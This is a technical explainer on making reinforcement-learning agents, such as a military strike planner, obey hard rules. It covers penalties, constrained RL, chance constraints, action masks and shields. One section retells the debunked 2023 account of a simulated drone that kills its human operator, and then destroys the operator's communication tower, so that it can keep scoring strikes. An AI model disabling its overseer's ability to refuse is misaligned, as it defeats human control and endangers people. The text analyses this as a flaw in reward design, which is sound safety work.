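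An infinite penalty works as a prohibition only if some policy can avoid violations entirely. *The Weakest Link* (2026), on training language models to reason within a cost limit, proves that as the penalty grows without bound, an optimal policy has no chance of a violation, provided that its value stays finite. If no policy can meet the limit, every policy scores minus infinity. The paper's answer is that no method could satisfy such a limit. That is fair when the limit is a budget that the designer can raise, but it helps less with a rule against straying, where wind gives every flight some small risk. A flight with a one in ten thousand risk of straying would then score the same as one that strays every time.

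Some common training methods also reward the agent for keeping its choices partly random, which helps it explore. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the theorem on safe value functions to such agents and finds a weaker guarantee. A large enough penalty can push the chance of an unsafe action below any chosen level, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

### Choosing the right plan and ranking the others

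Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, appear to contradict the finite-penalty theorem. They ask when a reward that is *scalar* (a single number) and *Markovian* (dependent only on the current state and action) can express several objectives, such as avoiding violations and succeeding in the mission. They prove that such a reward can reproduce a ranking of all policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. A penalty term is a weighted sum, with weight 1 on mission reward and $-K$ on violations.

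This rules out a lexicographic ordering that puts violations first and mission reward second, except in degenerate cases, such as when one objective is the same for every policy or when the two rank all policies identically or in exactly opposite order. It also rules out the objective "maximize reward, provided that violations stay below a threshold", unless every policy meets the threshold, no policy gets below it, or the two objectives rank policies identically.

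The three-plan example shows why the lexicographic case fails. With $K$ = 1,000, the detour scores 70, standing down scores 0 and the direct route scores −100, which is the correct lexicographic order. But policies can also mix plans. An agent that takes the direct route on one flight in a hundred and the detour on the rest has an expected reward of 70.3 and a risk of 0.002, so it scores 68.3. The penalty therefore ranks this agent far above standing down, although a lexicographic ordering would rank it below because standing down has no risk. Raising $K$ beyond 35,150 corrects this comparison, but an agent that takes the direct route on one flight in a million would then still rank above standing down.

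A fixed penalty cannot always reproduce a limit on risk, as a fourth plan shows. Suppose a shorter detour earns 75 with a risk of 4%, and the rule is that no plan's risk may exceed 5%. The rule excludes the direct route, and the agent should pick the shorter detour. For a penalty to give that result, $K$ would have to be both below 5/0.04 = 125, or the agent prefers the full detour, and above 25/0.16, which is about 156, or the agent prefers the direct route.

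Massiani and colleagues find a related problem when an agent may randomize. If the 5% limit applies to the average over many flights, the best policy takes the direct route one time in four and the full detour otherwise, for an average reward of 77.5. At $K$ = 150 the two routes tie, so this mixture is optimal under the penalty, but so is flying the direct route every time. At any other value of $K$, the agent never mixes them. They conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that permit some risk.

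The two theorems are compatible because Massiani and colleagues require only the best policy to be right, while Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking of policies to be right. Skalse and Abate point out that a designer can make any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state optimal by giving a reward of 0 for each action the policy would take and −1 for every other action. This construction is trivial and of little use to a designer who wants the agent to find the policy, because the designer must already know the policy to write the reward.

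They prefer the stricter requirement because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. It usually stops at one that earns a good reward, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. Such training could plausibly produce the agent that strays from the detour on one flight in a hundred. Their argument applies less to a planner that scores a short list of complete plans and picks the highest. For that planner, a large enough penalty can put every plan in the right order, although the next mission may need a larger one.

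### Ranking violations first

A designer who wants a lexicographic ordering can build it directly by having the agent compare plans first by violation probability and then by reward. The detour and standing down tie at zero violation probability, so the agent rejects the direct route, which has a probability of 0.2. It then compares the rewards of the remaining two plans and takes the detour. Multiplying the rewards by a million changes nothing, because the agent doesn't use them in the first comparison. Skalse and Abate cite specialized learning algorithms for this objective and for the threshold version.

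An agent of this kind departs from the standard theory of rational choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximizing the expected value of a single number. *Completeness* means that the agent can compare any two options. *Transitivity* means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. *Independence* means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them. The fourth axiom is *continuity*. As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains, it requires that when an outcome ranks between a better one and a worse one, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good as the outcome in the middle.

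Suppose a successful strike without a breach is worth 70, standing down is worth 0, and the penalty for a breach is $K$ = 7,000. The break-even point is then a 1% risk of a breach, since 70 − 0.01 × 7,000 = 0, and the agent strikes whenever the risk is lower. A lexicographic agent has no break-even point, because it prefers standing down at any risk above zero.

An agent can give up continuity and still be coherent. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still maximize expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers in which each later number matters only if the earlier ones tie. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) builds on this result to describe decision problems with lexicographic objectives.

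Everyday choices still give some support to continuity. People cross busy roads to buy coffee, accepting a tiny risk of death for a small pleasure, and a person who refused every such trade could hardly leave home. A lexicographic planner does refuse them. Given one plan with a risk of 0.0010 and a reward of 70, and another with a risk of 0.0009 and a reward of 5, it picks the second. Estimated probabilities are rarely exactly equal, so mission reward would rarely affect the choice, and the agent might stand down almost every time.

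The objection is strong against rules whose violation depends on chance, such as rules against straying across a boundary, but weaker against rules the agent can break only by choosing to, such as the ban on planning a false surrender. A planner can be certain of avoiding a false surrender when it selects a plan, so many plans tie at exactly zero risk and it can choose among them by reward. For boundary rules, a designer could treat all plans below some small risk as tied, but that turns the ordering into the threshold objective, which requires someone to choose the threshold.

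### Training with very large penalties

In theory, a designer who doubts whether a penalty is large enough can make it much larger, but training then gets harder. If the direct route has a 0.001 risk of a breach and the penalty is 30,000, the expected penalty is 30 per flight. But the agent loses nothing on nearly all flights and 30,000 on about one in a thousand. More than a third of all samples of 1,000 flights contain no breach, and in those the direct route looks better than the detour. Estimating the average penalty with a standard error of 10 points takes about 9,000 flights.

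When a breach does occur, a large penalty can outweigh everything else the agent has learned about the mission. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, write that an excessive penalty produces a cautious policy that fails to explore, while a small one cannot guarantee safety. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, list the need for careful tuning as a weakness of penalty methods, writing that poorly tuned penalties lead to either excessive caution or persistent violations. Some algorithms, including the one by Gao and colleagues, adjust the penalty during training.

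How large a penalty can be before it harms training depends on the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) tested penalties on agents whose unsafe actions a separate safeguard corrects. With a simulated quadrotor, only the higher penalties gave stable learning and fewer corrections. In a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal, a low penalty worked best. The navigation task is closer to the strike planner's, since in both the most rewarding route conflicts with the rule.

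Penalties can still work in practice despite these difficulties. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty methods found policies that did their tasks within the limits and outperformed a well-known constrained algorithm. But their theorem assumes that the agent computes the value of each state exactly. A neural network only approximates these values, and changing its estimate for one state can alter its estimates for others. A huge penalty outside the kernel can therefore distort the value estimates inside it. They write that it is an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety for such agents.

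### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone assigned to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each strike. In Hamilton's account, the drone earned points for destroying sites, and the operator sometimes refused permission, so the drone killed the operator. Its trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, and it instead destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send refusals.

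None of this happened, even in simulation. Hamilton later said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*. He added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reported on 2 June that the Air Force denied conducting any such simulations. The story is therefore evidence only of how one officer thought about reward design.

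As an argument it is sound, given its assumptions. Suppose a missile site is worth 10 points and the penalty for killing the operator is 1,000. Killing the operator to reach the site now scores −990, but destroying the tower costs nothing and still scores 10. The new penalty closed one route to the points and left the reason for seeking a route, which is that the drone earns points for strikes the operator would have refused. A penalty for the tower would leave the antenna, the power supply and the radio on the drone itself. (A real agent would find these routes only if its simulator included them and its training happened to try them, or if it could plan them from a model of the world.)

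The War Zone asked why the drone would only lose points for attacking friendly forces when its designers could have blocked such attacks, for instance with geofencing. A block on attacking the operator would hold however many points a missile site was worth, while a high enough value could outweigh a penalty. But like the penalty, the block would not have protected the tower unless the designers had extended it to cover the tower too.

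Changing what earns points addresses the cause more directly. If the drone scores only for strikes the operator has expressly approved, it gains nothing by silencing the operator, because silence no longer counts as permission. It could still gain by forging an approval.

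## What does constrained reinforcement learning guarantee?

A designer who cannot say how large a penalty should be may still be able to say how often a violation is tolerable. Constrained reinforcement learning starts from that rate and leaves the size of the penalty to the training algorithm. The usual formal model is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. The constrained version adds a cost $c$, which designers keep separate from the reward, and a budget $d$. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

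$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

A strike planner that makes one decision per mission needs no discounting. If the cost is 1 when a mission breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the share of missions that break it.

In the three-plan example with a budget of 5%, the solution is to fly the direct route on one mission in four and the detour on the rest. This mixture is worth 77.5 and has a violation rate of 0.25 × 0.2 = 5%, equal to the budget.

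### How training finds the price

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Lagrangian method as often the most practical way to train such policies. It combines the expected reward $J_R$ and the expected cost $J_C$ into one objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$ acts as a penalty per violation, but the algorithm adjusts it during training. A typical round has four steps:

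1. The agent flies a batch of simulated missions with its current policy and records the reward and the cost of each.
2. Two networks, the *critics*, learn from these records. One predicts reward and the other predicts cost.
3. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ if the violation rate was above the budget and lowers it if the rate was below. The update is $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d))$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
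4. The algorithm shifts the policy toward actions with a higher predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times their predicted cost.

Suppose $\lambda$ starts at zero, $\eta$ is 100, and the agent finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$ in every round. It begins with the direct route and breaks the rule on 20% of flights. That is 15 percentage points over the budget, so $\lambda$ rises by 15 per round and after ten rounds reaches 150, where the direct route and the detour score equally. If the agent flies the direct route once more, $\lambda$ rises to 165 and the agent switches to the detour. Its violation rate is now 5 percentage points under the budget, so $\lambda$ falls by 5 per round and returns to 150 after three rounds.

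The multiplier therefore settles around 150, the exchange rate that a fixed penalty would have to exceed. The agent flies the direct route in one round out of four, so its average over the whole cycle is the optimal mixture. But each round uses only one route, so a designer who stops training gets an agent that always flies the direct route or always takes the detour.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and wants to spend the rest at a point between them. Flipping a coin at every step solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards ensures that an agent learns to do this. The paper proves that an agent that keeps updating its multipliers while it acts will meet its limits in the long run, with probability one, and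 earn close to the best possible reward. The proof assumes, among other things, that some policy meets the limits with room to spare.

The proposed remedy is to keep updating the multiplier after training and to include its current value in the agent's state. A strike planner built this way would behave oddly for an agent under orders, because each mission without a breach would lower the penalty for the next breach, until the agent took the direct route again.

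Neural networks change more gradually than the agent in this example, so training can end at a mixture. They also react late. Belouadah and colleagues describe a "dual-lag effect", in which the agent commits violations while the multiplier is still small and becomes too cautious once it has grown. Their algorithm adds a correction whenever the agent is over the limit, and the correction is larger where changing the policy has less effect on the cost. It leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related instability. Because the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, the exact best response to a given policy is a multiplier of zero if the policy is under the limit and the largest allowed value if it is over. The paper's method avoids this "bang-bang" response, and its agents met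 the budget for average cost in all six settings tested on the HASARD benchmark. These methods bring an agent to its budget faster and more smoothly, but they don't change what the budget permits.

*Constrained policy optimization* (CPO) checks the limit at every update instead of relying on a multiplier that adjusts gradually. It considers only policies close to the current one, called the *trust region*, and picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the budget. Starting from the detour, it would raise the probability of the direct route step by step and stop at 25%. If no policy in the trust region meets the budget, the update ignores reward and reduces cost. The predictions are approximations, so a policy can still end up over the limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists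 no theoretical guarantee of safety for CPO or for the most widely used Lagrangian algorithms.

### Violations by design

The breaches in the optimal mixture are not errors. A staff officer who saw only the fourth mission's plan, with its 20% risk, could not tell that the other three missions made it acceptable.

The budget does pass one version of the test for a hard constraint, because raising the value of all missions together never pushes the violation rate above 5%. If a designer multiplies all rewards by $k$ and retrains the agent, the multiplier settles at $150k$ and the agent still flies the direct route one time in four.

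The result is different if only some missions become more valuable. Suppose one mission in four is worth ten times as much as the others. The direct route then gains 300 points on those missions and 30 on the rest, for the same risk. The optimal policy flies the direct route on every valuable mission and the detour on all the others. Because the limit applies only to the average violation rate, which is still exactly 5%, reward can override the rule on a single mission, and the agent takes the forbidden risk whenever the target is valuable enough.

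A planning tool may also depart from the policy that met the budget. Bagci and colleagues point out that the limit applies to plans drawn at random from the policy, whereas a decision-support tool would normally recommend the most probable plan. With a 5% budget, this makes the three-plan agent safer, because the detour is the most probable plan and the tool always recommends it. With a 15% budget, the direct route has a probability of 75%, so the tool would always recommend that route, which breaks the rule on 20% of missions.

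### One average, two contexts

Bagci and colleagues illustrate the weakness of averages with two equally likely contexts, A and B, and three options. A risky plan earns 1.0 but breaks a limit 60% of the time. A cautious plan earns 0.8. It is completely safe in context A, but in context B it breaks a limit one time in ten. The agent can also defer the decision, which is always safe and earns 0.3. "At most 5%" can then mean three different things:

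| Where the 5% limit applies | Choice in A | Choice in B | Mean reward | Violation rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over both contexts | Cautious plan | Cautious plan | 0.80 | 10% |
| Each context | Cautious plan | Cautious plan half the time, otherwise defer | 0.675 | 5% |
| Each plan the agent may choose | Cautious plan | Defer | 0.55 | 0% |

Under the average limit, the agent meets its budget exactly but breaks the limit in context B at twice the 5% rate. Bagci and colleagues later found trained planners that did the same.

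The policy with a mean reward of 0.675 is admissible when the limit applies to each context, but it isn't quite the best one because it leaves context A's 5% violation allowance unused. Taking the risky plan there one time in twelve would use up that allowance and raise the mean reward to about 0.683. A limit for each context stops the agent from moving violations between contexts, but the agent still has a reason to use each context's full allowance.

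An average also depends on how often each context occurs. If context B grows to 80% of missions, the policy that met the budget breaks the limit on 8% of them, even though neither the agent nor the rule has changed. The mix of missions changes often in war, so a guarantee based on last month's mix may be out of date.

### Haviv's objection

Without constraints, a policy that is optimal at the start is still optimal in every situation it leads to, a property known as Bellman's principle. Moshe Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that this principle can fail when a constraint limits averages.

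Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) work through Haviv's example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. An agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. Half the time, chance sends it down a branch where it spends 20% of its time in them, whatever it does. Otherwise it chooses between an option that earns 10 dollars per step and one that earns 20 dollars per step and spends 10% of its time in bad states. The agent has to refuse the second option, even though 10% is below the limit, because the average over both branches would be 15%. The bad branch therefore restricts the agent's choice even when the agent already knows it is not on that branch.

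The reverse can happen too, and it is more worrying for rules of engagement. Chong and colleagues imagine someone who wants to keep the risk of going broke before retirement to 30%. An ordinary life without a yacht carries less risk than that, which leaves part of the risk budget unused. If this person wins the lottery, the optimal policy is to squander the money. Winning is so unlikely that going broke afterward hardly affects the average risk, so the unused budget lets the policy exceed the 30% limit after a win.

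A strike planner could treat rare situations in the same way. Suppose one mission in fifty takes place beside a crowded border crossing. An agent that breaks the rule on all of those missions and no others has an average violation rate of 2%, well within a 5% budget. The rule would have no effect at the crossing, even though it may have been written for places like that.

Haviv's solution was to require the limit to hold on every path the process can take. Chong and colleagues reply that this makes the original example unsolvable, because no choice by the agent can prevent the branch whose 20% risk exceeds the limit. They suggest applying the limit only to what follows from a decision. The agent would then take the better option, because its 10% risk is below the 12.5% limit. A strike planner using this approach would check each plan's own risk against the limit, given what the planner knows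 when it chooses.

### Limits that do not rely on an average

Wachi and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of constraint in the literature. The table below gives the main forms and the two stricter readings by Bagci and colleagues. Here $z$ is a scenario, $\delta$ is a permitted probability, and $h(s)$ is a function that is positive in forbidden states. The last column shows the best policy in the three-plan example when $d$ and $\delta$ are 5% and a breach has a cost of 1.

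| Limit | Condition | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\big] \le d$ | Direct route one time in four |
| Per scenario | $\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sum_t c_t\big] \le \delta$ for every $z$ | Direct route one time in four |
| Chance constraint | $\Pr(h(s_t) > 0 \text{ for some } t) \le \delta$ | Direct route one time in four |
| Per plan | $\Pr(\text{violation} \mid s, a) \le \delta$ for every plan $a$ the agent may choose | Detour |
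| Every state | $h(s_t) \le 0$ for all $t$ | Detour |
| Almost-sure budget | $\Pr\big(\sum_t c_t \le d\big) = 1$ | Detour |

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of at least one breach during the whole mission. On long missions, this differs from a limit on expected discounted cost. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a breach 20 steps into the mission counts for only 12% of its cost, so a 5% limit on discounted cost allows such a breach on up to about 41% of missions. A 5% limit on the risk at each step doesn't keep the mission's risk to 5% either, because over 20 independent steps it allows a 64% chance of at least one breach.

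Chance constraints are hard to optimize directly, and Wachi and colleagues report that most researchers approximate them. One approximation limits the expected number of steps in breach, which is never less than the chance of any breach. If a designer holds the undiscounted expected number to 0.05, the chance of a breach is at most 5%. This limit can be too strict. A plan with a 1% chance of straying into the closed area for ten steps has an expected number of 0.1, so it fails the limit even though its chance of a breach is below 5%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also shows that a suitable expected-cost limit can imply a chance constraint, but that the two are not equivalent.

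A chance constraint still permits the mixture of routes, because the probability includes the agent's own random choice between them. The per-plan limit forbids the mixture but still permits a small risk, so it suits rules against outcomes that nobody can fully control.

A limit at every state is stricter than a limit on the average. For the closed area, $h$ could be the distance an aircraft has gone past the boundary. A single multiplier on the average cannot enforce the stricter limit, because it lets caution in one state offset a breach in another. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to supply a multiplier for each state. Its model assumes that each action has exactly one result, so the condition does not account for gusts of wind.

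### Carrying the budget in the state

Some orders grant a fixed allowance, such as at most three warning shots per encounter. An expected-cost limit of three constrains only the average, so an agent could comply by firing none in half of its encounters and six in the other half. An *almost-sure* limit requires the total to stay within the allowance in every encounter, apart from events of probability zero.

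An agent can follow such a limit only if it knows how much of the allowance is left. Designers therefore add the remaining budget $b_t$ to the state. It starts at $b_0 = d$ and changes after every step:

$$b_{t+1} = \frac{b_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ accounts for discounting. For warning shots $\gamma$ is 1, so the budget counts down from three. Wachi and colleagues show that the total stays within $d$ exactly when each step uses no more than the remaining budget. This turns a rule about the whole encounter into one the agent can check at each step. It also avoids Haviv's problem, because the remaining budget depends on what has happened in this encounter, not on what might have happened in others.

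Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a decision problem with an almost-sure limit on losses can be converted into an ordinary one without a separate constraint. *Saute RL* (2022) brought the method to deep reinforcement learning by adding the remaining budget to the state and making the reward depend on how much is left. More recent work focuses on using the remaining budget to guide decisions before it runs out. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) determines which states are still safe for each remaining budget. For example, a patrol with one shot left should avoid situations that could require two. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the remaining budget and time to set a maximum cost for the next action, and adjusts any proposed action that exceeds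 it.

These methods also have drawbacks. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that almost-sure limits can cause trouble for dynamic programming, the step-by-step computation of values on which much of reinforcement learning relies. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), one recent method that tracks a remaining budget guarantees safety while still achieving the best permitted reward, but it has to know how actions affect safety. An agent can count its own warning shots perfectly, but it cannot know in advance whether the wind will push an aircraft across a boundary. If every flight carries some small risk of that, the agent can meet an almost-sure limit only by standing down.

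If each breach has a cost of 1, a budget of 5% that must hold almost surely is the same as a budget of zero, because a single breach exceeds it.

### A budget of zero

Costs are never negative, so an average cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses this fact to express "never" as an ordinary CMDP with $d = 0$. The expected-cost, per-scenario and chance limits are then equivalent, and the three-plan agent has to take the detour however valuable the mission is. Most research uses positive budgets, such as 25 units of cost in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. Wagner and colleagues consider these appropriate for wear or battery use but not for catastrophic failures, because they consider no amount of those acceptable.

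The usual theory doesn't cover a violation limit of zero. Calvo-Fullana et al. and Belouadah et al. both assume that some policy stays strictly below the limit (the *Slater condition*), which is impossible here because a violation rate can't be negative.

The multiplier also behaves differently, because it can rise but never fall. In the three-plan example with $\eta = 100$, it rises by 20 per round and reaches 160 after eight rounds. The agent then switches to the detour, which reduces its violation rate to zero, so the multiplier stays at 160. Training has produced a fixed penalty just large enough for the training missions. If the agent later plans with the same multiplier and the mission is worth 7% more, it will fly the direct route. If the direct route's risk were 0.001, the multiplier would rise by only 0.1 per round and would take 300,000 rounds to reach the 30,000 needed to make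 the agent switch.

CPO has a different problem, which is that it can steer an agent away from safe behaviour the agent hasn't yet learned. Suppose a corridor is safe only if the aircraft turns halfway along it. An agent that hasn't learned to turn will commit violations when it enters. With a budget of zero, CPO then updates the agent only to reduce cost as fast as possible, which means avoiding the corridor. The agent then has little chance of discovering that the corridor can be flown safely. Wagner and colleagues prove that this can happen in a small example with the same structure, and they report that in practice CPO often ends with low cost and poor reward.

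Their own algorithm requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, so it can use the rest of the update to learn the turn. For finite problems with exact updates, they prove that the violation rate converges to zero and the reward converges to the highest that a policy without violations can earn. The version that trains neural networks is guaranteed to reduce the cost if its steps are small enough, but not to bring it to zero.

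### During training and afterwards

"Safe" can describe the finished policy or every policy the agent tries during training. Wachi and colleagues find that methods with a cumulative budget, whether it must hold in expectation or almost surely, are usually designed to be safe only once training has converged. Methods with a limit at every step are more often designed to guarantee safety during training as well.

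An agent needs some prior knowledge to stay safe throughout training. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) achieves the "zero constraint violation" of its title during learning, assuming the agent starts with a strictly safe policy. A strike planner has such a policy, since it can stand down. Zero violation here means that every policy the agent uses keeps its expected cost within the limit. If the limit is a 5% chance of entering a closed area, the agent may still enter it on one mission in twenty.

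A planner that breaks rules while training in a simulator harms nobody, so Wagner and colleagues explicitly exclude training from their guarantee. The finished policy matters more, but the theorems about it assume that training has converged and that missions resemble those in the simulator. A real training run ends when the time or money runs out, and its policy may still exceed the limit on violations.

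Gattami (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints*, explains why an agent that must learn a rule by trial and error will inevitably break it in the process. Gattami adds that the problem is straightforward if the designers already know which actions the rule forbids in each state, because the agent can then learn as usual while choosing only from the permitted actions.

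## Can forbidden actions simply be removed from the agent's choices?

If software can list the forbidden actions before the agent chooses, an action mask can remove them from the agent's options, and the designer doesn't need to set a penalty or a violation limit for them. Action masks are common in strategy games, where most of the commands an agent could issue are invalid at any given moment.

### How a mask works

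A policy network gives every action a raw score. A function known as *softmax* exponentiates each score and divides it by the total, which turns the scores into probabilities. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe how a mask changes this calculation:

1. A checker works out which actions are legal in the current state.
2. The software replaces the score of every other action with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000.
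3. Softmax gives those actions a probability of practically zero, and the legal actions share the rest in their old proportions.
4. The agent draws an action, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy using the masked probabilities.

In their example, four actions with equal scores each have a 25% probability. Masking one raises the others to about 33%. Training then leaves the masked action's score unchanged, because changing it would not affect any probability. They prove that these updates still push the masked policy toward higher expected reward.

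Suppose the designer of the three-plan strike planner masks the direct route. The agent then chooses between the detour, worth $70k$, and standing down, worth 0, so it takes the detour at every $k$. If bad weather closes the detour, the agent stands down, even if the direct route is worth a billion. The mask works because step 2 replaces the direct route's score. If the software only subtracted a fixed amount from that score, the mask would be a penalty, and a high enough score could outweigh it.

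A method called a mask may penalize forbidden actions instead of removing them. *VAM* (2026), a training method tested on chess, ends the attempt and applies a fixed penalty when a move is outside the permitted list. The paper treats this as a soft constraint.

The designer still has to decide which actions to remove. A checker that compared planned paths with a map would pass the direct route, because the path stays just outside the closed area and the aircraft enters only if enemy fire pushes it in. To mask the route, the designer needs an estimate of its 20% risk and a risk limit below that estimate. Bagci and colleagues check what they can before the flight and use a learned risk model to decide which of the remaining plans to admit.

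### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent earned a point each time a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought it back to base. To give an order, the agent had to choose a square containing a unit it could command, and there were usually only two such squares. A random choice was right one time in 8 on a 4×4 map and one time in 288 on a 24×24 map.

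| Map | Average return with a mask | Best average return with a penalty | Average return after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 1 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The penalty column shows the best of four settings, from no penalty to one point per invalid order. Even on the smallest map, agents with the one-point penalty harvested nothing. Most of the agents with a penalty learned to avoid invalid orders, but on the larger maps they also did almost no work, much as a strike planner could avoid violations by always standing down.

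For the last column, the researchers trained agents with a mask and tested them without it. On the 16×16 map, these agents chose an invalid square about 165 times in a game of at most 200 steps. They had learned to harvest but not which orders were valid, so the mask has to stay on after training.

These results come from four training runs per setting on one simple task. The experiment also covered only orders that the game cannot carry out, so the agent never gained by breaking the rule, whereas a rule of engagement often forbids something that would work very well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that masks make learning easier, but the claim that they still work when breaking the rule would be rewarded relies on the arithmetic of the three-plan example.

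Later work supports the finding about learning and offers an explanation. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that masks consistently outperform penalties when the valid actions depend on the state. An agent without a mask learns to avoid an action in states where it is invalid. Because one network handles all states, this also makes the action less likely in states the agent has not yet visited, including those where it is valid. A strike planner that has so far trained only near towns, where the rules forbid firing, could become less likely to fire even where the rules allow it.

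Designers often use penalties when they cannot compute a mask in advance. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) calls this approach "fundamentally flawed" for learning because it mixes a fixed fact (whether an action is permitted) with a reward that varies by chance. The paper proposes learning the mask separately.

### A corridor with no legal exit

A mask that checks one action at a time can let an agent reach a state where it has no permitted action left. Suppose an aircraft can attack a target in open country for 70 points or fly up a valley to a depot worth 100. The valley is too narrow to turn around in, and all the airspace beyond its far end is closed.

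| Position | Available moves | Legal moves | Can the aircraft still avoid a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | Enter the valley or stay out | Both | Yes, by staying out |
| First leg of the valley | Fly on | Fly on | No |
| Second leg | Fly on | Fly on | No |
| End of the valley | Left, right or straight ahead | None | No |

All moves up to the end of the valley are legal, so the mask permits them, and the agent enters because the depot is worth more. At the end, the mask forbids every move. Huang and Ontañón's method then gives every move the same huge negative score, so softmax assigns them equal probabilities and the agent picks a violation at random.

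The mask needs to block the entrance to the valley. As Massiani and colleagues explain, requiring the agent to avoid failure at each step is not enough, because the requirement may become impossible to meet later. A program can find the states from which compliance can always continue by working backwards:

1. Start with every state that complies with the rule.
2. Remove each state in which every available action might lead out of the set.
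3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

In the example, the program removes the end of the valley first, then the second leg, then the first. The remaining *safe region* is open country. A mask that blocks every action that might leave this region stops the aircraft from entering the valley, whatever the depot is worth. (When each action has only one possible result, the safe region is the viability kernel. When chance plays a part, it can be smaller, because each state in it needs an action that keeps the agent inside whatever happens.)

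In *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024) derive the same set by treating a hard constraint as an infinite penalty. They show that a policy with a finite cost exists only inside the largest region that some policy can guarantee never to leave. In one example, an energy store's level must stay between 0 and 1. The controller can change the level by up to 0.25 per step and random demand by up to 0.05, so the controller can keep the level within the limits from any permitted starting level.

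If demand could change the level by 0.3, slightly more than the controller can correct, the safe region would be empty. Starting from a level of 0, the store could fall to −0.05 even with the largest correction, so the program removes the levels nearest the limits. This narrows the limits and makes the next levels unsafe, so the program keeps removing levels until none remain.

### Building a shield

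A shield applies this computation to rules that may depend on the order of events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds a shield from a formal rule and a rough model of the environment.

They write the rule in *temporal logic*, which adds terms for time to ordinary logic. $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". The order to stay out of a closed area is

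$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{inside}$$

and an order to hold fire for two steps after each warning is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{warn} \rightarrow (\mathbf{X}\,\neg\text{fire} \wedge \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\neg\text{fire})\big)$$

Software translates the formula into an *automaton*, a small machine whose states record as much of the past as the rule requires. For the warning rule, the automaton counts down two steps after each warning, and firing before the count ends sends it to an error state. (This formula enforces only the wait. Another would have to require the warning.)

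Shielding works only for rules that are irreversibly broken at an identifiable moment. An aircraft that enters a closed area has broken the rule whatever it does next. A duty to help the wounded "eventually" has no such moment, because help could still come later. Someone would have to turn "the least possible delay" into a deadline before a shield could enforce the duty of care in Article 10.

The second input is a model, or *abstraction*, which lists what might happen after each action without giving probabilities. It can be crude, but it must include everything that can actually happen. The software combines the model with the automaton into a two-player game. The first player picks events that the model allows, and the second picks the agent's actions and loses if the automaton reaches the error state. The positions from which the second player can win, whatever events the first player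 picks, form the *winning region*, which is the safe region for this rule and model.

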